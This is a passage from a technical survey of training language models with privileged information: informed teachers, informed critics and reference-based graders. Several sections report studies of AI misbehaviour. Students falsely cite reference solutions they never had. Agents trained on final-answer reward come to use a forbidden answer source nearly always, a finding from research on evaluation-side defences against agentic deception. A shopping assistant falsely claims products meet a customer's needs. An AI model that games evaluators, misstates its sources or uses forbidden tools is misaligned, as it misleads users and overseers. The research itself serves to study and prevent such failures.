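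| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model on one of two sets of 800 correct responses. The model had written one set unaided, at about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other while seeing a full solution, at about 2,000. Training on the unaided responses changed accuracy little. Training on the guided ones cut it from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, an easier test. Mistakes in the data can't explain the drop, since all the responses were correct. But the sets differed in both length and expressed doubt,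 so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

To test the role of the doubt words more directly, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, without a privileged teacher, and penalised the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. The penalty probably also changed reasoning that merely happened to involve those words, but the result is evidence that suppressing doubt can reduce accuracy even when no worked solution is involved.

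The reverse intervention, adding doubt, helps. In the companion paper *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off failed attempts by two Qwen base models and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?". The models then reached the right answer in around 15% of cases, whereas continuing from 90% of the way through without the insertion almost never worked. In four reasoning models, only about a quarter of the second thoughts that no visible error had prompted were about reasoning that was wrong. Still, doubt without a specific cause may be the only way to find errors that produce no contradiction for the model to notice.

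On-policy training did not remove the problem. When the teacher saw full solutions, self-distillation reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56%. Removing the reasoning traces from the solutions made the drop in accuracy smaller. Updating the teacher during training made it larger. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is due to a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a still more confident teacher.

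These results differ from those of Hübotter and colleagues, who reported gains from a similar method that also shortened responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The chemistry questions in the earlier work came in only six types, and the programming problems were the same in training and testing. The mathematics set had 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests used new ones. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of training problems. With up to 128, self-distillation learned quickly and shortened responses by as much as a factor of eight, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO even in training. A concise style seems to suit familiar, repetitive tasks better than unfamiliar ones.

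### The same teacher with and without the solution

Kim and colleagues and the sceptics all compare training methods that differ in several ways. The cleanest evidence that the privileged information itself does harm comes from Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with thinking on, to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the student's own responses. The student's average accuracy across three competitions rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When they repeated the training with the worked solution in the teacher's prompt, accuracy instead fell to 35.0%. When the teacher given the solution was a copy of the student, accuracy fell to 30.8%.

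Self-distillation with full solutions lowered the average score of all five thinking models tested, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. With a thinking limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, but with 32,000 or more they did no better and often worse. The teacher wrote much shorter responses when it could see the solution and remained accurate, but the students learned its brevity more reliably than its accuracy.

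Kaur and colleagues traced this to particular points in the student's responses. They call a position a fork if the teacher's most likely next token has a probability below 25%, so that several continuations remain plausible. Seeing a full solution reduced the median share of positions that were forks from about 8.3% to 3.5% for a thinking model but hardly changed it for a model that answers directly. In one response that reached the right answer, the student began a correction with "but", and the informed teacher gave that word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the informed 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's use of "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Training with the same teacher without the solution left the rate nearly unchanged.

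The 4,096-token limit on training responses might have discouraged long reasoning, but the uninformed teacher's student improved under the same limit. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the loss of forks caused the drop in accuracy. Turning thinking off during training also prevented the harm. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 59.0% with thinking on at test time, compared with 59.1% before training. This fits the sceptics' finding that gains come mostly from students that train with thinking off. The harm appears when the student is trained on long deliberations, where doubt is useful.

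Counting doubt words is a crude way to detect this harm, because a model can repeat "Wait" without reconsidering anything. In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation made most doubt words rarer in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a DeepSeek model, "Wait" rose from 34,000 occurrences to 83,000 while the other doubt words declined. Both models became less accurate.

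### What the teachers have in common

If a student learns an average of informed teachers, the parts of their behaviour that differ from case to case should largely cancel out, while the parts they share should remain. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a pattern like this in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*. Self-distillation failed on mathematics, where each problem has its own solution, but worked when the privileged information was a rule common to all the examples, such as a preferred style or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). With one fixed prompt, the privileged information z has a single value, so there is only one informed teacher and nothing to average. This case is the most encouraging one for training written principles into a model.

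The contrast is consistent with the theory but could have another cause, because mathematics differs from style in other ways. A teacher can also mislead a student simply because the student's work has put it in a situation it would have avoided. The project page for *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that a 14-billion-parameter teacher answered 62.1% of graduate-level science questions correctly when it reasoned from the beginning, but only 46% when it had to continue from a student's partial attempt.

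Sometimes the shared behaviour is citing the privileged information itself. In an example from *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), a trained student calculates an answer, writes that "the reference solution" disagrees, and starts again, although it has no reference solution. Students in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) also mentioned "the given solution" when they had only the question. Solutions differ from one problem to the next, but every informed teacher has one to cite, so the habit of citing remains after averaging. Such citations are false statements about where an answer came from. In a medical assistant, the equivalent would be citing a patient's record it had never seen.

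The teacher's signal may also be a poor guide to correctness. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Harne and colleagues (2026) found that the informed teacher follows the reference more closely than correctness. Much of the supervision fell on punctuation and common words such as "the", and the loss per token was about the same for right and wrong responses. A student whose argument is better than the reference's can still incur a loss wherever its wording differs.

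### Showing the teacher less

The simplest remedy is to make the teacher's behaviour depend less on things the student can't see. In the dose example, a developer could withhold the record and tell the teacher only that the dose depends on body weight. The teacher would then have a reason to ask about weight, and the student could copy the question.

Several experiments favour showing the teacher less than the full solution. Kaur and colleagues found that showing it only the final answer did less damage to long reasoning than showing it the full solution, but also produced smaller gains at short lengths. *PreSO* (2026) compares full solutions with hints that give a key step but not the answer. Accuracy declined steadily over training with the solutions but held up with the hints. The hints also shifted the teacher's predictions in a more consistent direction across problems, which a student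 that learns an average would need. Tian and colleagues found that, for their two larger students, the best abstract description of a problem beat its full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, two of the three kinds of description also beat the full solution on average.

Giving the teacher less information does not always help, however. The smallest student in that study did best with full solutions. Shrestha and Tessier's abstract hints produced much worse students than a solution to the wrong problem did, and in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an unrelated problem and its solution helped more on average than the correct final answer alone. A very short context may fail to make the teacher reason in a way worth copying. The critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that an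 intermediate level of abstraction looks best. It also reports that critiques matched to the student's errors produced gains, while rubrics preserved the variety of a student's responses but improved accuracy only a little.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 kinds of privileged information on three students and three sets of agent tasks. It found that developers can't reliably choose among them by how much each improves the teacher's own answers, because a teacher can score well by using leaked information that never reaches the student. A better predictor was how strongly the teacher's signal concentrated on the steps where the student had gone wrong.

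### Correcting the teacher's signal

Another option is to show the teacher the whole solution and then remove the part of its signal that a student should not copy. Shen and colleagues run the model with the solution but without the question, to see what the solution predicts by itself. In the early stages of training, this reference-only signal was larger than the teacher's total signal, and the part that depended on the question partly opposed it. Their method, Purified OPSD, replaces the teacher's probabilities with the target

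P(v) ∝ P₀(v) · exp((log T(v) − log R(v)) / β).

Here v is a candidate token, P₀ is the original model's probability given only the question, T is the teacher's probability given both the question and the solution, and R is the probability given the solution alone. A larger β keeps the target closer to P₀. Suppose the original model chooses between "Wait" at 10% and "So" at 90%, and that for "Wait", T is 2% and R is 1%. Ordinary self-distillation would push "Wait" down towards 2%. With β = 1, the purified target raises it to about 18%, because "Wait" is twice as likely given both the question and the solution as it is given the solution alone.

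Shen and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary self-distillation on four reasoning models. But the method is designed for text that the student might memorise, and it may not remove a hidden fact. For example, a patient's record without a question does not lead to any particular dose. The teacher recommends a dose only when it has both, so the formula would treat the dose as transferable, and the student would still learn to guess.

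In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the teacher's internal activations while it computes its targets. They add one direction that discourages references to the solution and another that encourages reconsideration. The student then showed both behaviours as often as the untrained model did, and it was more accurate than with ordinary self-distillation. This treats two known symptoms, and a developer would have to identify any others before treating them.

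A more general approach is to train the teacher to be easier to follow. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) works out which teacher probabilities would move the student toward higher reward, and uses this condition to guide the teacher's training. *RAIL* makes the teacher's internal representation keep what both agents can see and discard what only the teacher sees. In one test, only the teacher knew which corner of a grid was the target. Probes on its representation identified the corner 25.4% of the time (chance is 25%), but always recovered the agent's position, which the student could also see. In the dosing example, a teacher with a representation like this could no longer act on the child's weight.

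### Testing advice from hindsight

Knowing how a case turned out can help a teacher find a good rule, even when the student could not have known the outcome. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) applies this idea to a model that chooses between pairs of proposals. A teacher reviews the student's mistakes with hindsight and suggests conditional rules. Each rule must depend only on information about a proposal that the model will have when it is used, and a rule is kept only if it passes an automatic check on separate cases. For the dose question, a teacher who learns that a child was drowsy the next day could suggest the rule "ask for the weight if the message does not give it". The rule "give this child 120 milligrams" would not qualify because it depends on the record.

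*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) proposes putting the privileged information in an agent's context during practice attempts and training on the results, instead of training the agent to match the informed model's token probabilities.

### Hidden facts that the student can infer

The averaging result also suggests when a well-informed teacher should help. The student learns an average over the values of z that are plausible given x, so the more x reveals about z, the less the student has to guess. If the fever message mentioned a toddler, and 95% of such messages concerned children, the forward-KL student would give the child's dose a probability of about 93%.

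Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, rely on this to teach models about users' unspoken beliefs and goals. A simulator keeps a record of an invented user's goals, values, mood and current concerns, and updates it at every turn. The simulator generates the user's messages from this record, and an assistant called the Oracle, which can read the record, writes the replies. The student trains on the conversation and the Oracle's replies without seeing the record. Wang and colleagues show that the best possible student reproduces the Oracle's average reply over all the states that fit the conversation, the same q̄ as in the dose example. Unlike in the dose example, the hidden state produced the user's messages, so the messages contain evidence about it.

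They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,244 examples, which combined these dialogues with questions and answers about the simulated users. On a test of writing replies that respect a user's earlier preferences, Qwen's score rose from 23.4% to 56.8%, and Llama and OLMo gained 40.9 and 26.6 points. Training on the dialogues alone raised Llama's score from 24.5% to 66%, while training on the questions and answers alone lowered it slightly, so the gain came from the Oracle's replies. On a separate test of predicting what a character believes, Qwen and Llama gained 13 and 24.8 points but OLMo lost 8.2, so learning to personalise replies evidently does not guarantee a better understanding of other people's beliefs.

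These comparisons are with the original models and other personalisation methods. They do not include a student taught by the same assistant when that assistant had no access to the record, so they can't show how much the privileged information contributed. Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 conversations. Their criteria included whether each reply fitted the user's hidden state, but not whether someone reading only the conversation could have inferred that state. When the state can't be inferred, the student learns to treat the user as a typical person who might have written those messages, whereas a better assistant would ask the user.

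## The view that the extra information belongs with the judge

When a teacher can see facts that the student cannot, copying the teacher leads the student to guess. One response is to leave the student's targets alone and give the privileged information z to the grader, which sets the reward, or to the critic, which predicts it. Venkatraman and colleagues favour the critic. They argue that distillation from an informed teacher adds a second objective and so changes which student counts as best, while an informed critic can leave the original objective unchanged.

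### The policy gradient with a baseline

Suppose the student is in situation s, takes action a and receives reward R. For a language model, s is the prompt plus the answer so far, and a is the next token. The simplest update to the student's weights is

R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the student gives to a. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in weights that makes a more likely, and R sets its size. Averaged over many actions, these updates increase the expected reward, but single updates are noisy. If all rewards lie between 90 and 100, every action gets a strong push upwards, and the student improves only because better actions get slightly stronger pushes.

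Reinforcement learning therefore replaces R with the advantage R − b, where the baseline b is usually the critic's forecast. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged. The student's probabilities always sum to 1, so the pushes cancel when weighted by how often the student takes each action:

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The same argument works for a baseline b(s, z) that uses privileged information, provided that z does not help predict the student's action once s is known. For fixed s and z, the student then still takes each action with probability π(a | s), so the baseline multiplies the same sum, which is zero. A patient's record meets this condition in the dose example because the student cannot see the record or change it with its reply.

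To see the effect on noise, suppose half the questions concern a child and half an adult. The student asks for the weight half the time and gives the child's dose the other half. As before, the right dose earns 1, the wrong dose −4 and asking 0.8. An ordinary critic forecasts the overall average, −0.35. A critic with the patient's record forecasts 0.9 for a child and −1.6 for an adult. The table shows how much each outcome would change the student's score for asking.

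| Baseline | Child, asks | Child, gives child's dose | Adult, asks | Adult, gives child's dose | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary critic | 0.575 | −0.675 | 0.575 | 1.825 | 0.575 | 0.78 |
| Critic with the record | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.575 | 0.39 |

All three versions teach the student to ask, and the student learns this at the same average rate in each. The informed critic halves the variance because it removes the part of the reward that depends only on who the patient was.

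More generally, extra information cannot make the best possible forecast worse:

E[(R − E[R | s, z])²] ≤ E[(R − E[R | s])²].

A real critic may fall short of the best forecast, and Venkatraman and colleagues warn that too much added context can make it less accurate. But z can help even if it adds no information in principle. For example, a sudoku puzzle already determines its solution, but a critic with the solved grid does not have to solve the puzzle before judging a move. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows a related benefit for simple linear critics, where privileged information removes the errors that arise when different situations look the same to the student.

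### Two ways to introduce bias

The cancellation fails if z depends on the action. In the extreme case, the critic receives the actual reward, so its forecast is perfect, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing. Giving the critic later parts of the same answer, or a grader's comments on it, can distort the update in the same way. This rules out several signals that developers might want. A critic may have the child's weight, a reference answer or a rubric, but not a critique of the student's reply or a report of how the child was the next day. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage compared with self-distillation, which can use feedback on a finished answer. Their critic may still read the student's other attempts at the same problem and the rewards for them, because the student wrote them independently.

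Using the critic's forecast in place of the actual reward also introduces bias. When the only reward comes at the end of a long answer, many algorithms use bootstrapping, which gives each token partial credit for how much it changed the forecast, V(s_next, z) − V(s, z). The first term depends on the token the student has just chosen, so errors in it do not cancel. If the critic wrongly forecasts higher rewards for longer answers, the student gets credit for adding words.

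A setting called λ controls how much the update relies on later forecasts, and λ = 1 uses only the actual reward. Even λ = 0.99 can be low for a language model, because the weight on the final reward falls to about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, a training run that was stable at λ = 1 became unstable at 0.99. But a little bias can be worth accepting. Venkatraman and colleagues found that, with both ordinary and informed critics, students earned higher rewards at a λ of about 0.9999, which keeps 40% of the weight over 8,192 tokens, than at λ = 1.

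A less obvious version of this problem appears in research on robots and games, where a simulator can give the critic the full state of the world. A common design gives the critic only that state, without the student's history of observations. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that this design is unsound, and *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) confirms that it is biased for tasks of fixed length. For example, the expected reward depends on whether the assistant has already asked for the patient's weight, but a critic with only the patient's record and not the conversation cannot take this into account. Baisero and Amato instead give the critic both the state and the history. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that any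 signal that depends on the state gives unbiased updates, so the critic does not need the full state. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state.

### Experiments with informed critics

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in four settings, with λ = 1 so that the critic could affect learning only by reducing noise. They compared GRPO's group average, an ordinary critic and an informed critic. Two settings used puzzles from a reasoning collection, one with a single attempt per puzzle and the other with eight, and in both the informed critic had the correct answer. In the third, the student predicted a program's inputs or outputs, and the informed critic had the student's three other attempts and their rewards. The fourth was the sudoku task, in which the student filled in one cell at a time.

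The informed critic produced the highest reward in all four settings, and its advantage over the ordinary critic was largest on sudoku. On the program task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. These rewards were measured during training and averaged over two or three runs, so they show faster or better learning on the training tasks, not skill on new ones. The critics needed extra hardware, such as six machines instead of four on sudoku.

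*Best Practice Critic Optimization* does test the model on new problems, and the results depend on the amount of training data. The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already sometimes solve. Giving the critic the reference answer made training reward rise faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. An unbiased critic can still have this effect. The run generated about 1,000 answers per problem, and with less noise the student began overfitting sooner.

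With 40,300 problems, the same kind of critic improved both training speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions gave a smaller benefit, though they were available for only 7,300 of the problems. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, with a language model scoring each response against a rubric. Giving the critic the rubric as well improved its forecasts but not the student's performance. The task may have been too easy for better forecasts to matter, but the result is discouraging because this experiment is the closest to value learning.

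*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on new problems. Its critic reads one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem when the student has produced both. If all the other attempts failed, the critic reads two of them and the correct answer. Averaged over five sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.3%, compared with 43.5% for an ordinary critic and 45.2% for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 51.6%, compared with 47.9% and 48.3%.

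*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared critics with and without extra information and found almost no gain from it. By the last token of an answer, the predictions of a critic given the reference answer and a worked solution accounted for 97% of the variance in reward, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the students' accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size tested. The two critics were nearly identical at the start of an answer, so the informed one may have become more accurate only after the student had made its important choices.

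Larger batches also average out noise, which limits what any critic can add. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with critic-based training in which all the critics were informed. In mathematics, the best critic-based version led by 2.7 points with four answers per update, but it had no clear lead with 1,024 or more. For agents doing command-line tasks, critic-based training with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computing time. A critic is therefore most useful when attempts or judgments are hard to collect in large numbers. That may often be true in value learning, since a physician can't grade thousands of answers per update.

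### Changing what earns reward

A better critic helps the student pursue whatever the grader rewards. If the grader gives higher scores to long answers, an informed critic will help the student learn to write long answers sooner.

Correcting that preference requires giving the grader more information. Developers can do this by training a reward model on evaluators' reasons or by using probes as rewards, but the simplest method is to put a reference answer in the grader's prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with 11 language models as graders. Each grader chose between two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with human judgments from five datasets. The graders agreed with people 79.1% of the time when they had references written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and 73.7% of the time without references.

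The instructions for using the reference mattered as much as the reference itself. Two earlier prompts with a reference but little guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. An instruction only to pick the response more similar to the reference gave 77.7%. The best prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. In the dose example, discouraging extra content could correct a grader's preference for longer responses, but it could also penalise a useful warning that the pharmacist's model reply omitted.

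Shi and colleagues then used these graders for training. They first trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate references from DeepSeek-V3, then trained each on its own comparisons of pairs of responses. Grading with the reference raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with grading without it. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that the graders and judges share.

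A reference is no help with actions that the grader cannot see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate a result about this problem from earlier work. Let J be the true value of a student's behaviour, J_obs the value the evaluator assigns, and Δ = J_obs − J the amount by which the evaluator overrates it. If behaviour B gets the highest possible J_obs but the truly best behaviour is A, then

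Δ(B) − Δ(A) ≥ J(A) − J(B).

This follows from J_obs(B) ≥ J_obs(A). If B is truly worse by 0.3, the evaluator must overrate B by at least 0.3 more than it overrates A. Training on the evaluator's scores therefore favours behaviour whose faults the evaluator misses.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with three models that answered factual questions by searching. The models also had access to a forbidden source of correct answers, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Before training, they used the forbidden source in less than 1% of cases. After training, they used it in at least 99.7%, and their success rate without it, which had been between 16% and 33%, fell to zero.

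Some of the information an evaluator lacks is about events that have not happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues argue that an evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the assistant can influence that prediction. One of their shopping assistants, trained on immediate ratings, falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Hindsight ratings are instead based on a simulated outcome. They argue that even if the simulation contains mistakes, the assistant's claims cannot influence those mistakes, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on the assistant's answer, so it would bias a critic, but a grader can use it because the aim is to reward good consequences.

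In a test of the trained assistants, 200 people each shopped for an item that had to meet a stated requirement. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Value is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with the maximum given for the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
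|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, so an evaluator without hindsight would have missed the difference. The benefit also extended beyond shopping to tests of factual accuracy, where the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. However, a language model supplied the training ratings, and it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than to simulate the long-term effects of advice about a career or an illness.

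### Behaviour that the student never tries

A grader can reward only what the student does. If the student asks for the child's weight in 1% of its replies, about 8% of groups of eight replies will include the question. If it asks in 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand will. When every attempt earns the same reward, a perfect critic helps no more than GRPO's group average, because it predicts that reward correctly and the advantage is zero. Venkatraman and colleagues had this problem with formal mathematical proofs, where their usual model got no training signal, so they had to switch to another. An informed teacher can help in such cases because it can raise the probability of a token that the student has never sampled.

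Rewards based on hidden facts can also teach a student to guess. Suppose a small share q of questions about fever medicine concern adults. Always giving the child's dose earns 1 − 5q on average, and asking earns 0.8. If q is below 4%, a student that maximises reward will stop asking, and adults will get the wrong dose.

The result is worse if the grader only marks the dose right or wrong against a reference answer. A reply that asks a question then gets no credit, while even a poor guess is sometimes right. A reference answer written with the record in view, such as "120 milligrams", makes this kind of grading likely. To avoid it, the grader has to use the record to work out what would happen after each reply, so that a question gets credit for the correct dose that follows.

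## What makes a training-only signal teach the task or invite a shortcut?

The four views may disagree partly because the experiments behind them use very different kinds of privileged information z, from solved sudoku grids to random numbers. Theory suggests that four properties matter: whether the ordinary input x predicts z, whether z helps explain why the label is correct or only identifies the example, how strongly z predicts the label, and whether a model takes z as input or learns to predict it.

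### A linear model

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, study a model simple enough to solve exactly:

y = x·w + z·v + noise.

Suppose y is the score an evaluator gives an answer, x lists features of the answer, such as whether it doses by weight, and z records how strict the evaluator is. The student has to learn w, the weights on the features in x. Strictness shifts the scores without affecting which answer is better, so a student trained without z has to treat it as noise. A teacher that sees both x and z can subtract the effect of strictness and estimate w more accurately.

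The teacher learns from n labelled examples. It then predicts scores for those and for further, unlabelled examples that also include z, and the student learns to match these predictions from x. If x and z are independent and each feature has a variance of 1, the expected squared error in the student's weights is

- d_x (σ² + ‖v‖²) / (n − d_x − 1) for ordinary regression, and
- d_x σ² / (n − d_x − d_z − 1) with the teacher and unlimited unlabelled examples.

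Here d_x and d_z are the numbers of features in x and z, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The teacher removes ‖v‖², the variance due to z, from the numerator. But it also estimates a weight for every feature of z, which shrinks the denominator.

The table applies this model to 50 labelled examples, ten features in x with a weight of 1 each, and σ² = 1.

| What z contains | What the teacher sees | Error without z | Error with the teacher |
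|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness with a large effect (‖v‖² = 4) | x and z | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus 20 irrelevant features | x and z | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| Strictness with a small effect (‖v‖² = 0.1), plus 20 irrelevant features | x and z | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Strictness with a large effect | z only | 1.28 | 10 |
| The score without its noise, x·w | z only | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the teacher does harm because the error from estimating 21 extra weights exceeds the small benefit of including how strict the evaluator is. Adding one more feature to z helps only if it explains more than 1/(n − d_x − d_z − 1) of the remaining variance, about 2.6% for the first feature here. In the fourth row, the teacher receives information about the evaluator but none about the answer, so its predictions are unrelated to x and the student learns weights of zero. In the last row, x determines z completely,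 and the student can recover w almost perfectly because the teacher has only one number to estimate.

Without unlabelled examples, a teacher that sees both x and z makes no difference to the student. Least squares makes the teacher's errors on its training examples uncorrelated with x, so regressing its predictions on x gives the same weights as regressing the labels on x. Provodin and colleagues calculate that the student would do slightly worse than ordinary regression in this case, but they drop a small term that exactly cancels the difference.

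In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) use a similar linear model but have no separate student. They keep the teacher's weights and, for each new case, replace the missing z with its average value given x, which they assume is known. This is provably better than ignoring z if z adds enough variance to the labels, or if its average value varies in a way that a linear function of x cannot capture. The unlabelled examples in Yang and colleagues' method similarly let the student average over z.

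Averaging removes only the errors that x does not predict. Suppose an evaluator overrates long answers and explains each time that the longer one is "more thorough". The teacher's predictions then contain an extra term for length, and the student adds it to w. More data brings the student's estimate closer to the wrong weight. A signal that x predicts is therefore easier to learn, whether or not it is correct. The part of a signal that x does not predict is harmless when the student only estimates a score, but it leads to guessing when the student must choose an action, as in the dose example.

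### Signals that predict the label too well

Yang and colleagues tested distillation on three public collections of search results, using the features most correlated with the label as z. They scored each model by how close its top eight results came to the ideal order. A teacher given both x and z improved the student's score by 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5% over training on the ordinary features alone. A teacher given only x improved it by at most 1%. This supports Vapnik's view, because the two methods differ only in whether the teacher has z. As the linear model suggests, unlabelled data were plentiful, with only 2% to 9% of queries used as labelled examples. Teachers given only z raised the score by 7.7% on one collection but lowered it by 5.4% and 15% on the others.

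They also trained a model to predict purchases from Amazon's search logs. The table shows scores relative to a model trained without a teacher.

| What the teacher sees besides the query and product title | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| The product's position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the shopper clicked on it | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the shopper added it to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

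Position made the teacher only slightly better but helped the student about as much as clicks did. The differences between the last three students are too small to rank them with confidence. Averaging the losses from all three teachers gave the best student, at 1.112.

In another test, Yang and colleagues generated a single artificial feature and varied how closely it matched the label. As the match improved, the student got better and then worse. They suggest that a teacher with a near-copy of the label reproduces even the label's noise, which the student then has to fit. Their theorem shows that adding weak features to z can hurt because the teacher has more weights to estimate. It does not establish the noise explanation, since a single strong feature does no harm in the linear model.

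*Coupled Training with Privileged Information and Unlabeled Data*, by Shi, Hagrass and Klusowski (2026), proposes a way to limit a misleading teacher's influence. The method trains the teacher g and the student f together to minimise

Σ_labelled (y − f(x))² + Σ_unlabelled (g(x, z) − f(x))² + λ Σ_labelled (y − g(x, z))².

The middle term pulls the two models' predictions towards each other, whereas ordinary distillation moves only the student's. When λ is very small, the teacher can match the student's predictions, and z has no effect. When λ is very large, the teacher has to fit the labels closely, and the method becomes ordinary distillation. In the ideal case, the teacher's prediction is a weighted average of the best prediction from x alone and the best prediction from x and z, with weight nλ/(m + nλ) on the latter, where m is the number of unlabelled examples. With 200 labelled and 10,000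 unlabelled examples, the two predictions get equal weight at λ = 50. A developer can choose λ by testing on held-out labelled examples.

Shi and colleagues tested joint training on predicting which bank customers would open a term deposit. The privileged information, z, included the length of the sales call, and they deliberately corrupted it. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.0893 without z, 0.0928 with ordinary distillation and 0.0881 with joint training, which beat training without z in 22 of 26 runs. In a second test, predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, ordinary distillation raised the error from 77.3 to 83.3, while joint training lowered it to 72.6. Those figures come from one division of the patients, but joint training also beat both alternatives in six of eight divisions. Joint training avoided the harm from a poor teacher,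 but compared with ignoring z, it reduced the error by only about 1% for the bank and 6% for the voice recordings.

The guarantees cover squared-error regression with restricted kinds of models, not neural networks. Penaloza and colleagues' joint training of language models has a similar design, since it penalises the teacher for moving away from the student.

Another way to limit the teacher's influence is to use z to set how much each example counts, as SVM+ does. In a study of fine-tuning agents, Li and colleagues gave the original model a hint about the agent's next action and measured how much the hint raised the probability of the recorded text. If a token's probability rises from 40% to 70%, for example, the hint has closed half the gap to certainty. They averaged this effect over each turn and used it to set how far training moves the model towards the recorded text. They never trained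 the model to match the hinted probabilities. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 59 of 89 software tasks, the same number as with ordinary imitation, and kept more of its other abilities. With a second model, the method preserved other abilities but lost some performance on the target task.

### Signals that identify the example

A record of who labelled an example, and how quickly, can help when some labels are wrong, even though it doesn't explain why a label is right. Collier and colleagues give this record, z, to one head of the two-headed network that Provodin and colleagues later examined. Only that head's errors update the shared layers. If one annotator clicks at random, the head with z can learn to expect random labels from that person, which reduces the need for the shared layers to memorise the mistakes.

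The method raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1% on photographs labelled by crowd workers, with each worker's identity, speed and experience as the training-only signal z. Filling in the average value of z for new photographs worked equally well. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.5%. Provodin and colleagues reran a simulated version and found the same benefit when z was always zero, so the architecture might account for such gains.

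*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test because it kept the two-headed design and changed what z contained. The table shows percent accuracy on four sets of photographs with many wrong labels.

| What z contains | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No z, ordinary network | 55.0 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
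| Information about the annotator | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
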